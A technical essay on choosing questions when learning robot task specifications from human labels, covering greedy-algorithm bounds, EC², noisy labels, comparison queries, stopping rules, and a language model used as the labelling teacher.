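
These factors measure the learner against the best plan for the same traces, so they don't guarantee few questions when the best plan itself needs many. In the earlier problem where each candidate allows the robot to visit exactly one of eight cells, greedy selection is optimal but still needs up to seven questions.

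Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain the success of greedy rules by a form of diminishing returns. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers arrive. The amount of belief that a label removes has this property. Let a be the original probability of the remaining candidates that satisfy a trace, and b that of the remaining candidates that violate it. A "yes" has probability a/(a + b) and removes b, and a "no" has probability b/(a + b) and removes a, so

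expected removal = 2ab/(a + b)

Further labels can only reduce a and b, and the expected removal falls with them, so a question that is nearly useless now cannot become valuable later. If the best plan would remove a certain amount of belief in k questions, at least one of those questions would remove about 1/k of it if asked now. The greedy learner finds a question at least that good each time. The belief still to be removed therefore shrinks by a constant factor every k questions, which is where the logarithm comes from.

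Expected information gain does not have this property. In the example, "c" provides 0.29 bits at the start but a full bit once only B and C remain, even though its expected removal falls from 0.095 to 0.05. The guarantee still covers a learner that maximizes information gain, because when yes-or-no labels are error-free, maximizing information gain and maximizing expected removal both select the trace whose acceptance probability is closest to one half.

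Diminishing returns also reduce computation. A trace's old score is an upper limit on its new one, so a program can skip every trace whose old score is below the best new score found so far. Golovin and Krause report that this made their greedy algorithm about 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor selection problems.

### The corrected theorem

Golovin and Krause originally claimed that, for any suitable adaptive submodular objective, a greedy rule needs at most ln(Q/η) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan. Q is the value of the objective that the learner has to reach, and η is a margin such that any value within η of Q must equal Q. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof. Golovin and Krause then replaced the factor with its square and left open whether the original bound was true.

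Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni later improved the result in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019). They proved a bound with a single logarithm, but their bound also grows with the number of available questions. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan removed that dependence in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022), proving a factor of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) for objectives that depend only on the answers received. For N equally likely formulas, the factor is 4(1 + ln(N − 1)).

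*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) disproves the original claim with a case where Q and η both equal 1, so that the original factor and its square would both require the greedy rule to be optimal. The task is to get one positive test result. Test a is positive if coin 1 or coin 2 shows heads, test b if coin 3 or coin 4 does, and test c if coin 1 or coin 3 does. A fourth test is always positive but costs more. The first three tests are equally promising, so a greedy learner may begin with c. The best plan uses a and then b, which together cover all four coins. Starting with c costs 15% more on average, and a computer search found a case where the greedy rule costs 30% more.

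The flaw matters little for generalized binary search, because Dasgupta and others had obtained logarithmic factors with different proofs. It matters more for methods whose guarantees depended on the general theorem.

Measured losses are much smaller than any of these bounds. Al-Thani and colleagues tested a greedy learner that identified a toxin by asking about symptoms. With 79 symptoms and about 400 toxins, it averaged about 8.7 questions, within 0.03% of the Huffman limit. With only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, it stayed within about 4% of the limit. They had filled in missing entries at random, which probably made the questions split the toxins more evenly and the task easier. A version space of formulas may have fewer even splits.

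A stronger guarantee does not necessarily mean fewer questions. Zhuo and Nagarajan propose asking the question that eliminates the most candidates on average, using the belief to predict the label but counting every eliminated candidate equally. The factor in their guarantee, 8(1 + ln N), does not grow when some candidates are extremely unlikely. But with the earlier belief that gives D and E probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50, the rule selects "d c", which eliminates 2.8 candidates on average, over "d c d", which eliminates 2.5. That choice leads to an average of 2.15 questions instead of 1.85.

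### Formulas that lead to the same behaviour

A learner can also waste questions by distinguishing between formulas when the difference would not affect what the robot does. All five candidates accept "c d", so a robot that only has to behave acceptably can charge and then deliver without asking any questions, however uncertain it is about the formula.

Questions become useful if unnecessary charging or delivering is penalised. Suppose the robot does as little as the formula allows and, when it must do both, charges first because the charger is on its way. It then delivers under A, charges under B, and performs "c d" under C, D and E. The learner therefore only needs to find out which of these three behaviours is required.

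*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that generalized binary search can do very badly at this kind of problem, in which the learner has to find the right group of hypotheses but not the right member. In the problem with eight cells, suppose the robot needs to know only whether its target is cell 8, because that cell requires a key. One question about cell 8 would settle this. But each of the eight traces separates one candidate from the other seven, so generalized binary search may ask about the other cells first and need 4.4 questions on average. With 1,000 cells, it could need about 500.

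Measuring information about the group solves that problem, but Golovin and colleagues construct another in which this measure also fails. There are 1,024 groups, numbered in binary, and each contains two hypotheses that differ only in a hidden switch. The learner has three useful kinds of question:

- One question reveals the position of the switch.
- Ten questions each ask for one binary digit of the group's number, but the answers are reversed if the switch is off.
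- For each group, one question asks whether it is the right one.

The best approach is to find the position of the switch and then ask for the ten digits, which takes 11 questions. But on its own, the switch's position gives no information about the group, and neither does a digit that may be reversed. A learner that maximizes its immediate information about the group therefore tests the groups one by one, which takes about 512 questions on average. Choosing questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer improves the next decision, fails for the same reason. Returns do not diminish here, because learning the switch's position makes the ten questions about digits useful.

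### Cutting edges between groups

Golovin and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called EC², for equivalence class edge cutting. It draws an edge between every two hypotheses in different groups and weights it by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A label cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The learner asks the question that cuts the most weight on average, and stops when no edges remain, because all the surviving hypotheses are then in the same group.

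In the hidden-switch problem, revealing the switch rules out half of the hypotheses and cuts 75% of the weight. Each digit question does the same. EC² therefore selects these questions first, even though none of them provides immediate information about the group.

The robot's three behaviours also show the difference. The table uses the earlier belief, with probabilities of 0.05 each for A and B, 0.10 for C, 0.30 for D and 0.50 for E.

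| First question | Bits about the formula | Bits about the behaviour | Edge weight cut | Average questions to find the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.29 | 0.29 | 54% | 1.95 |
| d c | 0.72 | 0.27 | 97% | 1.35 |
| d c d | 1.00 | 0.11 | 77% | 1.85 |

A learner that maximizes information about the formula chooses "d c d", and one that maximizes information about the behaviour chooses "d" (or "c", which scores the same). EC² chooses "d c", which is the best start. The person will answer "no" to "d c" with probability 0.80, which leaves only D and E, and the robot can then act without finding out which is correct. A "no" to "d" has probability 0.95 but still leaves B to be ruled out.

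The learner can compute the remaining weight without comparing every pair of hypotheses, which would be slow. The weight is half the difference between the square of the total remaining probability and the sum of the squares of the groups' probabilities. EC² therefore needs about as much computation per trace as expected information gain.

Golovin and colleagues' guarantee for EC², a factor of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1, relied on the flawed theorem. The weight that EC² cuts depends only on the labels received, so Al-Thani and colleagues' theorem applies instead and gives a factor four times as large.

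The grouping holds only while the robot's circumstances stay the same. If the charger moved and delivering first became quicker, C would lead to a different behaviour from D and E, and the learner would have to ask again. EC² also assumes that each formula belongs to exactly one group, but several behaviours may be good enough for the same formula.

### Mislabelled traces

Wrong labels create the same kind of problem. Suppose the learner knows that the person would mislabel exactly one trace in a pool of M, but not which one. Golovin and colleagues replace each formula with M copies, each of which reverses the formula's label on a different trace. One copy of the target formula then agrees with every answer. The copies of each formula form a group, and the learner only has to find the right group, provided that any two formulas differ on at least three traces.

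Generalized binary search treats copies of the same formula as different hypotheses, so it may choose a question that only reveals which label was wrong. EC² groups the copies and ignores the differences between them. But if every label could be wrong independently, each formula would have 2ᴹ copies for a pool of M traces, far too many to list when M is 5,000.

For such cases, Golovin and colleagues developed an approximation called EffECXtive, which needs only the probabilities of the original hypotheses. It chooses the question expected to most increase the sum of the squares of these probabilities. This sum is largest when one hypothesis has probability 1.

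They tested it on choices between lotteries, with four economic theories as the hypotheses. Simulated people usually preferred the lottery that their theory favoured, but sometimes chose the other. Uncertainty sampling, generalized binary search and the value of information all did significantly worse than random questions. Expected information gain did better than random, and EffECXtive did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. Uncertainty sampling probably did badly because the hardest choices to predict are between lotteries that a person values almost equally, and those choices reveal little about the person's theory.

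EffECXtive can also help when labels are error-free. In the example where A and E each have probability 0.40, it ranks "d" and "d c d" equally, above "d c". Starting with either of the top two leads to the best average of 1.9 questions. EffECXtive looks only one question ahead, but its score favours isolating a likely candidate. One example is not enough to show that it would usually beat information gain.

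With noisy labels, the learner may have to accept some risk of error. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that uncertainty can remain even after the learner has used every available test, so the learner can no longer cut all the edges.

### Looking two questions ahead

A learner can look two questions ahead by evaluating each trace together with the best follow-up question for each label. For every pair of traces, it counts the candidates that both traces satisfy. These counts, together with the counts for each trace alone, give the sizes of all four groups of candidates that the two labels could leave.

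With 5,000 traces and 1,000 candidates, there are 25 million ordered pairs of traces, so a two-step search takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ checks, compared with 5 × 10⁶ for a single step. A third question would raise this to about 10¹⁴. If the learner only counts candidates, it can store their labels as bits and process 64 at a time, which reduces the two-step search to about 4 × 10⁸ operations. It can also limit the first question to a shortlist of the 50 best traces, which takes 2.5 × 10⁸ checks. In the five-formula example, even a shortlist of two would have included a better start, because "d" and "d c d" came just behind "d c".

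How the learner scores each pair also matters. In that example, "d c" and its best follow-ups provide a total of 1.72 bits, compared with 1.52 for "d" and its follow-up, so a learner that only added up the information would still choose "d c". But the plan that starts with "d" finishes after one question 40% of the time, so its first two rounds use 1.6 questions on average instead of 2. A better score adds the expected number of questions to the remaining entropy, since each remaining bit will take at least one more question on average. The score is 2 + 0.10 = 2.10 for "d c" and 1.60 + 0.30 = 1.90 for "d", so the learner chooses "d", which has the lower score.

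*Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) gives an algorithm that plans a set of questions at a time. The set should divide the candidates into groups that are each at most about half the original size, even if no single question comes close to doing so. A set that takes little enough effort to answer always exists, because the best plan must also ask such questions before it can finish. The algorithm looks for a low-effort set, asks its questions until few enough candidates remain, and then plans another. With N candidates, its average effort is at most 7.3 log₂ N times the lowest possible, and its worst-case effort is at most 3.65 log₂ N times the lowest possible. For 1,000 candidates, those factors are about 73 and 36, so the guarantee alone is not a reason to prefer the algorithm to a greedy rule.

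Before using lookahead, a learner can calculate how many questions it could save on average, at most. It simulates its greedy rule with each candidate as the target, averages the number of questions, and subtracts the Huffman limit. The version spaces at any one stage of the greedy plan do not overlap, so each stage takes no more checks than choosing the first question. If the possible saving is only a small fraction of a question, lookahead is not worth the wait. Lookahead is most useful when few candidates remain, some are much more likely than others, and there is good reason to trust those probabilities. With about 20 candidates or fewer, the learner can calculate the best plan exactly.

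The temporal logic learners built by Shah and colleagues, Gavran and colleagues, and Roy and Huang all choose one question at a time, so their experiments do not measure how many questions lookahead would save. Roy and Huang's learner chose only about six traces per run when it could query any trace. A 10% reduction, similar to that in the five-formula example, would have spared the person less than one question per run.

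## Wrong answers, comparisons between traces and when to stop asking

If the person mislabels a single trace, a learner with a strict version space may discard the target and never consider it again. Even a careful person is likely to make at least one such mistake in a session. Roy and Huang's learner needed about twenty labels for its largest targets. Someone who mislabels 5% of traces, with independent errors, would get all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

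Suppose the target for the charging and delivering robot is E, which forbids a delivery before the first charge, and the learner considers all five candidates equally likely. It asks about "d c", and the person mistakenly accepts the trace, so only A, B and C remain. The person then correctly rejects "d" and "c", which leaves C, the formula that allows charging and delivering in any order. The learner can't detect the mistake from these answers, because C is consistent with all three labels.

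### Recovering from a wrong label

A learner with a belief can recover from a wrong answer if it allows for errors. In the table, the learner assumes a label error rate of 10% and always asks about the trace with the highest expected information gain. The person gets only the first answer wrong.

| Question | Answer | Belief in C | Belief in D | Belief in E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
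| 1. d c | yes (wrong) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2. d | no | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3. c | no | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4. d c | no | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5. d c | no | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6. d c d | no | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 7. d c d | no | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

After three answers, E still has a probability of 0.08, and "d c" is again the most informative question. The learner therefore repeats it without a special rule for detecting mistakes. Recovery takes seven labels, compared with two if the person never makes a mistake and the learner is built on that assumption.

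A simpler remedy is to ask every question three times and accept the majority answer. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. At 5%, it is wrong 0.7% of the time, so the chance of getting twenty questions right rises from 36% to 86%. The learner can skip the third repetition when the first two answers agree, so the twenty questions take about 42 labels. Maintaining a belief uses labels more efficiently because the learner repeats a question only when that helps. At a 10% error rate, a label on a trace that divides the belief evenly provides 0.53 bits, while majority voting provides about 0.37 bits per label.

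Repeating a question works only if the errors are independent. A person who overlooks the early delivery in "d c d" may overlook it every time. A different trace that tests the same rule, such as "d d c d", gives the person a better chance of noticing.

A learner can also look for answers that cannot all be right. The learner in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Ameesh Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) uses a solver to find an automaton of limited size that agrees with every answer. If there is none, the solver identifies a set of conflicting answers, called an unsatisfiable core. The learner can drop these answers or ask the person to correct them. The core does not show which of its answers is wrong, so dropping all of them can also discard correct ones. In a test with simulated errors, the learner needed more queries as the error rate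 rose.

Many mistakes never cause a conflict. Like LtlTalk, a learner that asks only about distinguishing traces never runs out of candidates. To find mistakes, it also has to ask questions whose answers it can already predict, which would be useless if the person were always right. In the example, once C is the only candidate left, a "no" to a second question about "d c" would show that something is wrong.

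### When the target is not among the candidates

A learner can also fail when every label is correct. Suppose the person wants the robot's last step to be a delivery, which none of the five candidates expresses. The person rejects "d c", which leaves D and E, and accepts "d c d", which leaves D. The learner returns D, so the robot will always charge before it finishes, although the person would have accepted a delivery alone. The learner never asked about "d" because D and E both reject it.

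Allowing for label errors does not solve this problem, because a formula outside the list has zero probability and no answer can raise it. If the learner assumes a 10% error rate and asks about each of those two traces twice, four correct answers raise the probability it assigns to D to 0.95. If it then asked about "d" and the person said "yes", it would treat the answer as probably a mistake.

The learner can check whether its best-fitting candidate conflicts with more labels than the error rate would explain. At a 5% error rate, the target would conflict with four or more of twenty labels only 1.6% of the time. If the target is on the list, the best-fitting candidate cannot have more conflicts than the target, so four conflicts would be a good reason to search a larger class of formulas. This check also depends on asking some questions whose answers seem obvious.

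An unsatisfiable core can result from a wrong label or from a class of formulas that is too small. To help determine which, the learner can repeat the questions in the core. If the person changes an answer, a wrong label is the likely cause. If all the answers stay the same, the learner should consider more complex formulas.

### Asking which of two traces is better

Ameesh Shah and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes when comparing two traces than when labeling one, so their learner asks both kinds of question. In a comparison, the person can prefer either trace, call them equally good, or say they are incomparable.

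To learn about acceptability from such answers, the learner needs an assumption that connects the two. The paper assumes that preferences are membership-respecting, meaning that a person never considers an unacceptable trace as good as or better than an acceptable one. If the person prefers trace x to trace y, the learner can then remove every candidate that accepts y but rejects x. If the person considers them equally good, it can remove every candidate that accepts only one of them. For the charging and delivering robot, a comparison of "d" and "c" has these results.

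| Answer | Candidates removed |
|---|---|
| "d" is better | B |
| "c" is better | A |
| Equally good | A and B |
| Incomparable | None |

The assumption can fail if the person answers a different question from the one intended. For example, a passenger may prefer a fast ride that breaks a rule to a slow one that obeys it, and the learner would then remove the target specification.

Even when the assumption holds, comparisons cannot always replace labels. A passenger who always prefers the slower of two rides gives answers that fit every speed limit, so the learner still needs labels to find the limit. If the learner had the person's ranking of 15 traces from worst to best, it could use binary search to find where they become acceptable with only four labels. But sorting 15 traces takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case.

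### Choosing between a label and a comparison

The learner has to choose a trace to label, a pair to compare, and which of the two questions to ask. Ameesh Shah and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Find two candidates that agree with all the answers so far.
2. Collect up to four traces, including at least one that distinguishes the two candidates.
3. Choose the trace whose least helpful label would leave the fewest of the sampled candidates, and choose a pair of traces in the same way.
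4. Estimate how much each question would reduce the full set of candidates, and choose one of the questions.

With a sample of two candidates, a label on a distinguishing trace always removes one of them. A comparison is certain to remove one only if each candidate accepts a trace that the other rejects, and the person can compare those two traces. Among the robot's five formulas, only A and B each accept a trace that the other rejects. In each of the other nine pairs, one formula is a stricter version of the other. Candidates that all fit the same demonstrations often differ in this way, so comparisons may be less useful after demonstrations.

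The designer sets a cost for each label and each comparison, for instance 8 and 1. The program then scores a question by its loss:

loss = (cost of the question ÷ cost of the dearer type) × share of candidates that remain

A lower loss is better. The program treats the choice between the two questions as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. Two rules, called experts, recommend probabilities for each option. The pessimistic expert uses the worst-case loss, leaving out the case where the traces are incomparable. The historical expert uses the average loss from earlier questions of each type, so it favours labels if the person often cannot compare the traces. An algorithm called exp4 gives more weight to the expert whose recommendations have worked better, and guarantees that the total loss will not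 be much higher than with the better expert alone.

The loss formula can make the program prefer a useless low-cost question to a good high-cost one. For example, if labels cost 8 and comparisons cost 1, a label that halves the candidates has a loss of 0.5, while a comparison that removes none has a loss of only 0.125. A score based on the information gained per unit of cost would avoid this.

### Results with automata and monotone predicates

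Ameesh Shah and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers. In one task, a robot already knew that it must avoid lava and reach a charger, and had to learn that it must dry off between entering water and charging. The target was an automaton. As labels were weighted more heavily relative to comparisons, the learner replaced each label with an average of 2.03 comparisons. L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata, needed 11 labels. When a label was weighted four times as heavily as a comparison, the new method used fewer labels than L* but asked more questions in total. Both methods also needed two equivalence queries.

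The other main experiment used monotone predicates, which resemble the monotonic STL templates described earlier. The learner had to find the longest journey a passenger would accept and the smallest comfortable distance from other cars. Over 100 random targets, the learner needed about 2.4 more comparisons for each label it avoided. When labels still took fairly little effort, adding comparisons sometimes also increased the number of labels.

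The paper's appendix gives results for the Tomita languages, seven standard test problems for automaton learning. The table shows the averages when a label has a weight of 8 and a comparison has a weight of 1. It leaves out equivalence queries, whose number was the same for both methods. The weighted totals are calculated from the reported averages.

| Language | Labels only: labels | Both types: labels | Both types: comparisons | Labels only: total cost | Both types: total cost |
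|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

Comparisons more than halved the total cost for language 5 but raised it for languages 4 and 7, where the learner asked for about 80 comparisons. The weakness in the loss formula may be part of the reason. When labels and comparisons had the same cost, using both raised the total for all seven languages. For a larger version of language 4, with the cost of a label again set to 8, the learner asked for 219 comparisons on average, far more than most people would answer.

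None of these targets was an LTL formula, and some automata have no equivalent formula. One of the paper's scaling tests uses such automata, which accept a sequence only if its length is a multiple of some number. The method would still work for LTLf, because a learner with a list of formulas can check each one against a comparison by evaluating it on both traces. It is unknown how many labels this would save.

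### The evidence that people label traces badly

The case for comparisons depends on people being worse at labelling traces than at comparing them. Ameesh Shah and colleagues cite three papers for this claim, but none appears to test it.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, say that preferences are more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Ameesh Shah and colleagues repeat the claim but compare preferences with membership queries instead. The original argument is that people have difficulty steering a robot arm with many joints, but that is no reason to expect errors when they watch a robot and answer yes or no.

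The other two papers compare ways of rating images. In *Beyond Likert ratings* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2021), 73 children aged five and six judged how trustworthy faces looked, on a rating scale or by picking the best and worst of a set. In *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment* (Phelps, Naeger and colleagues, 2015), readers judged the sharpness of ten versions of a chest X-ray. A similar study of CT scans, *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, found that a measure of agreement between six observers rose from 0.665 to 0.785 when they compared pairs instead of using a five-point scale.

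These studies support comparisons over rating scales, where people have to decide what a "4" means. A membership query asks whether a behaviour breaks a rule that the person already has in mind, which may be much easier than rating. Comparisons can also be difficult, as when a person is asked whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, an example from *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). A designer considering comparisons should first measure how often people make mistakes with each kind of question.

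### When to stop

Roy and Huang's exhaustive rule stops only when no trace can distinguish the remaining candidates. A learner that allows for errors never reaches this point, because every candidate keeps some probability.

Such a learner can stop when another question is no longer worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stop when the result is negative for every question. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes or how many similar questions the person has already answered. The designer has to express it in bits, and the choice affects the result. In the earlier example with one wrong answer, the best question after the third answer has an expected gain of 0.297 bits. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per question, the learner stops there and returns C, the wrong formula. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, it stops after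 the seventh answer, when another question would provide only 0.03 bits, and returns E, the correct formula.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for learning from preferences, but with membership queries it can stop too early because it considers only the next question. In the problem with eight cells, where each candidate allows the robot to visit exactly one, suppose the rule subtracts 0.6 bits for each question. The learner then asks nothing, because the first question provides only 0.54 bits. But finding the target would provide 3 bits and take 4.4 questions on average, for which the rule would subtract only 2.6 bits.

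A learner can also test its final formula on random traces. Roy and Huang fix the formula, draw P traces from a chosen distribution and ask the person to label them. If all the labels agree with the formula, then with confidence 1 − δ, its error rate on that distribution is at most

ln(1/δ)/P

If the error rate were higher than some value ε, all P tests would agree with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴾ, which is no more than e^(−εP). Setting e^(−εP) equal to δ gives the bound. If all of 60 tests agree, the error rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Unlike the guarantee for the exhaustive rule, this bound does not require the target to be on the list.

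Roy and Huang applied the tests to formulas from their top-3 rule, which often stops too early.

| Traces | Wrong formulas | Exposed within 60 tests | Exposed within 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 44 | 44 | Not needed |
| Environments | 135 | 3 | 21 |

The tests failed in environments because an agent that acts at random rarely reveals the mistake. The wrong formulas that passed had an estimated error rate of at most 0.2%. At that rate, 60 tests have an 11% chance of finding an error and 300 tests have a 45% chance. The bound still holds, since 0.2% is well below 5%, but it only covers random behaviour. A robot trained to satisfy its formula may often produce traces that random actions almost never produce, so tests on traces the robot would choose would be more relevant.

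Random tests also require many labels. On free traces, switching to the exhaustive rule adds at most about 2.5 labels on average, far fewer than 60.

The tests also assume correct labels. If the person mislabels 5% of traces, a perfect formula has a 5% chance of passing all 60 tests. The learner should ask again about any trace that fails, or compare the number of failures with the expected number of mistakes.

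### Hints about what is wrong

A person who rejects a trace may also be able to say why. Roy and Huang's learner can ask for two levels of hint. At Level 1, the person chooses a type of problem, such as a missing event or events in the wrong order. At Level 2, the person states part of the requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", and the learner receives it as a formula. In the robot's pickup-and-delivery task, this hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

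The learner can use a hint to rank the candidates, so that it considers formulas of the suggested kind first, or to prune them, so that it considers other formulas only if none of the suggested kind fits the labels. The table shows the results under the exhaustive rule with a simulated teacher.

| Hint | Free traces: labels | Free traces: successes out of 100 | Environments: labels | Environments: successes out of 80 |
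|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 100 | 12.5 | 80 |
| Correct Level 1, ranking | 16.0 | 100 | 12.4 | 80 |
| Correct Level 1, pruning | 14.6 | 100 | 10.5 | 80 |
| Wrong Level 1, ranking | 15.7 | 100 | 12.6 | 80 |
| Wrong Level 1, pruning | 13.7 | 74 | 8.8 | 43 |

When wrong Level 2 hints were used for pruning, successes on free traces fell to 58. Wrong pruning hints cut the success rate to between 54% and 74%, while wrong ranking hints did no harm. Pruning fails for the same reason as a strict version space. If a formula of the wrong kind fits all the labels, the learner never widens its search to include the target.

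Correct pruning saved only about two labels per run, a small benefit for that risk. Ranking saved almost none under the exhaustive rule, but under the top-3 rule it raised the number of successes in environments from 40 to 64 out of 80. A learner with a belief could similarly use a hint to raise the probability of the formulas that fit it without ruling out the others.

### A language model as the teacher

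A language model can answer many more questions than a person would tolerate. In *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a description of the task and answers membership queries. The learner looks for a small automaton that fits the answers, and a separate program proposes further labels by analysing demonstrations. In the experiment, a robot had to avoid lava and reach a charger, drying off first if it got wet.

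The model could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and when it answered "unsure", the learner ignored the answer and asked something else. The "unsure" option clearly improved the results, because without it the model often reasoned that it was unsure and then made up an answer. A person could have the same option for traces that are hard to judge.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also found that asking about traces that distinguished two small automata worked at least as well as L*. L* produced more questions that made little difference to the result, and each was another chance for the model to give a made-up answer.

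The model's errors are unlikely to be independent. The system stores each answer and reuses it if the question comes up again, so repeating a question provides no new evidence. It also adds earlier answers to the prompt, so one mistake could influence later answers. In a published transcript, the model often checks only one of the three rules before answering. If it consistently ignored the drying rule, its answers would all fit an automaton without that rule, and the learner would find no contradictions. The paper does not measure how often errors occur together, and its model, Mixtral-8x7B, is far weaker than current ones.

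Demonstrations provide a partial check because they do not come from the model. Even when the description contained all three rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing demonstrations to find a good automaton. A person could also check the learned automaton by labelling a few traces that it and the closest alternatives classify differently.
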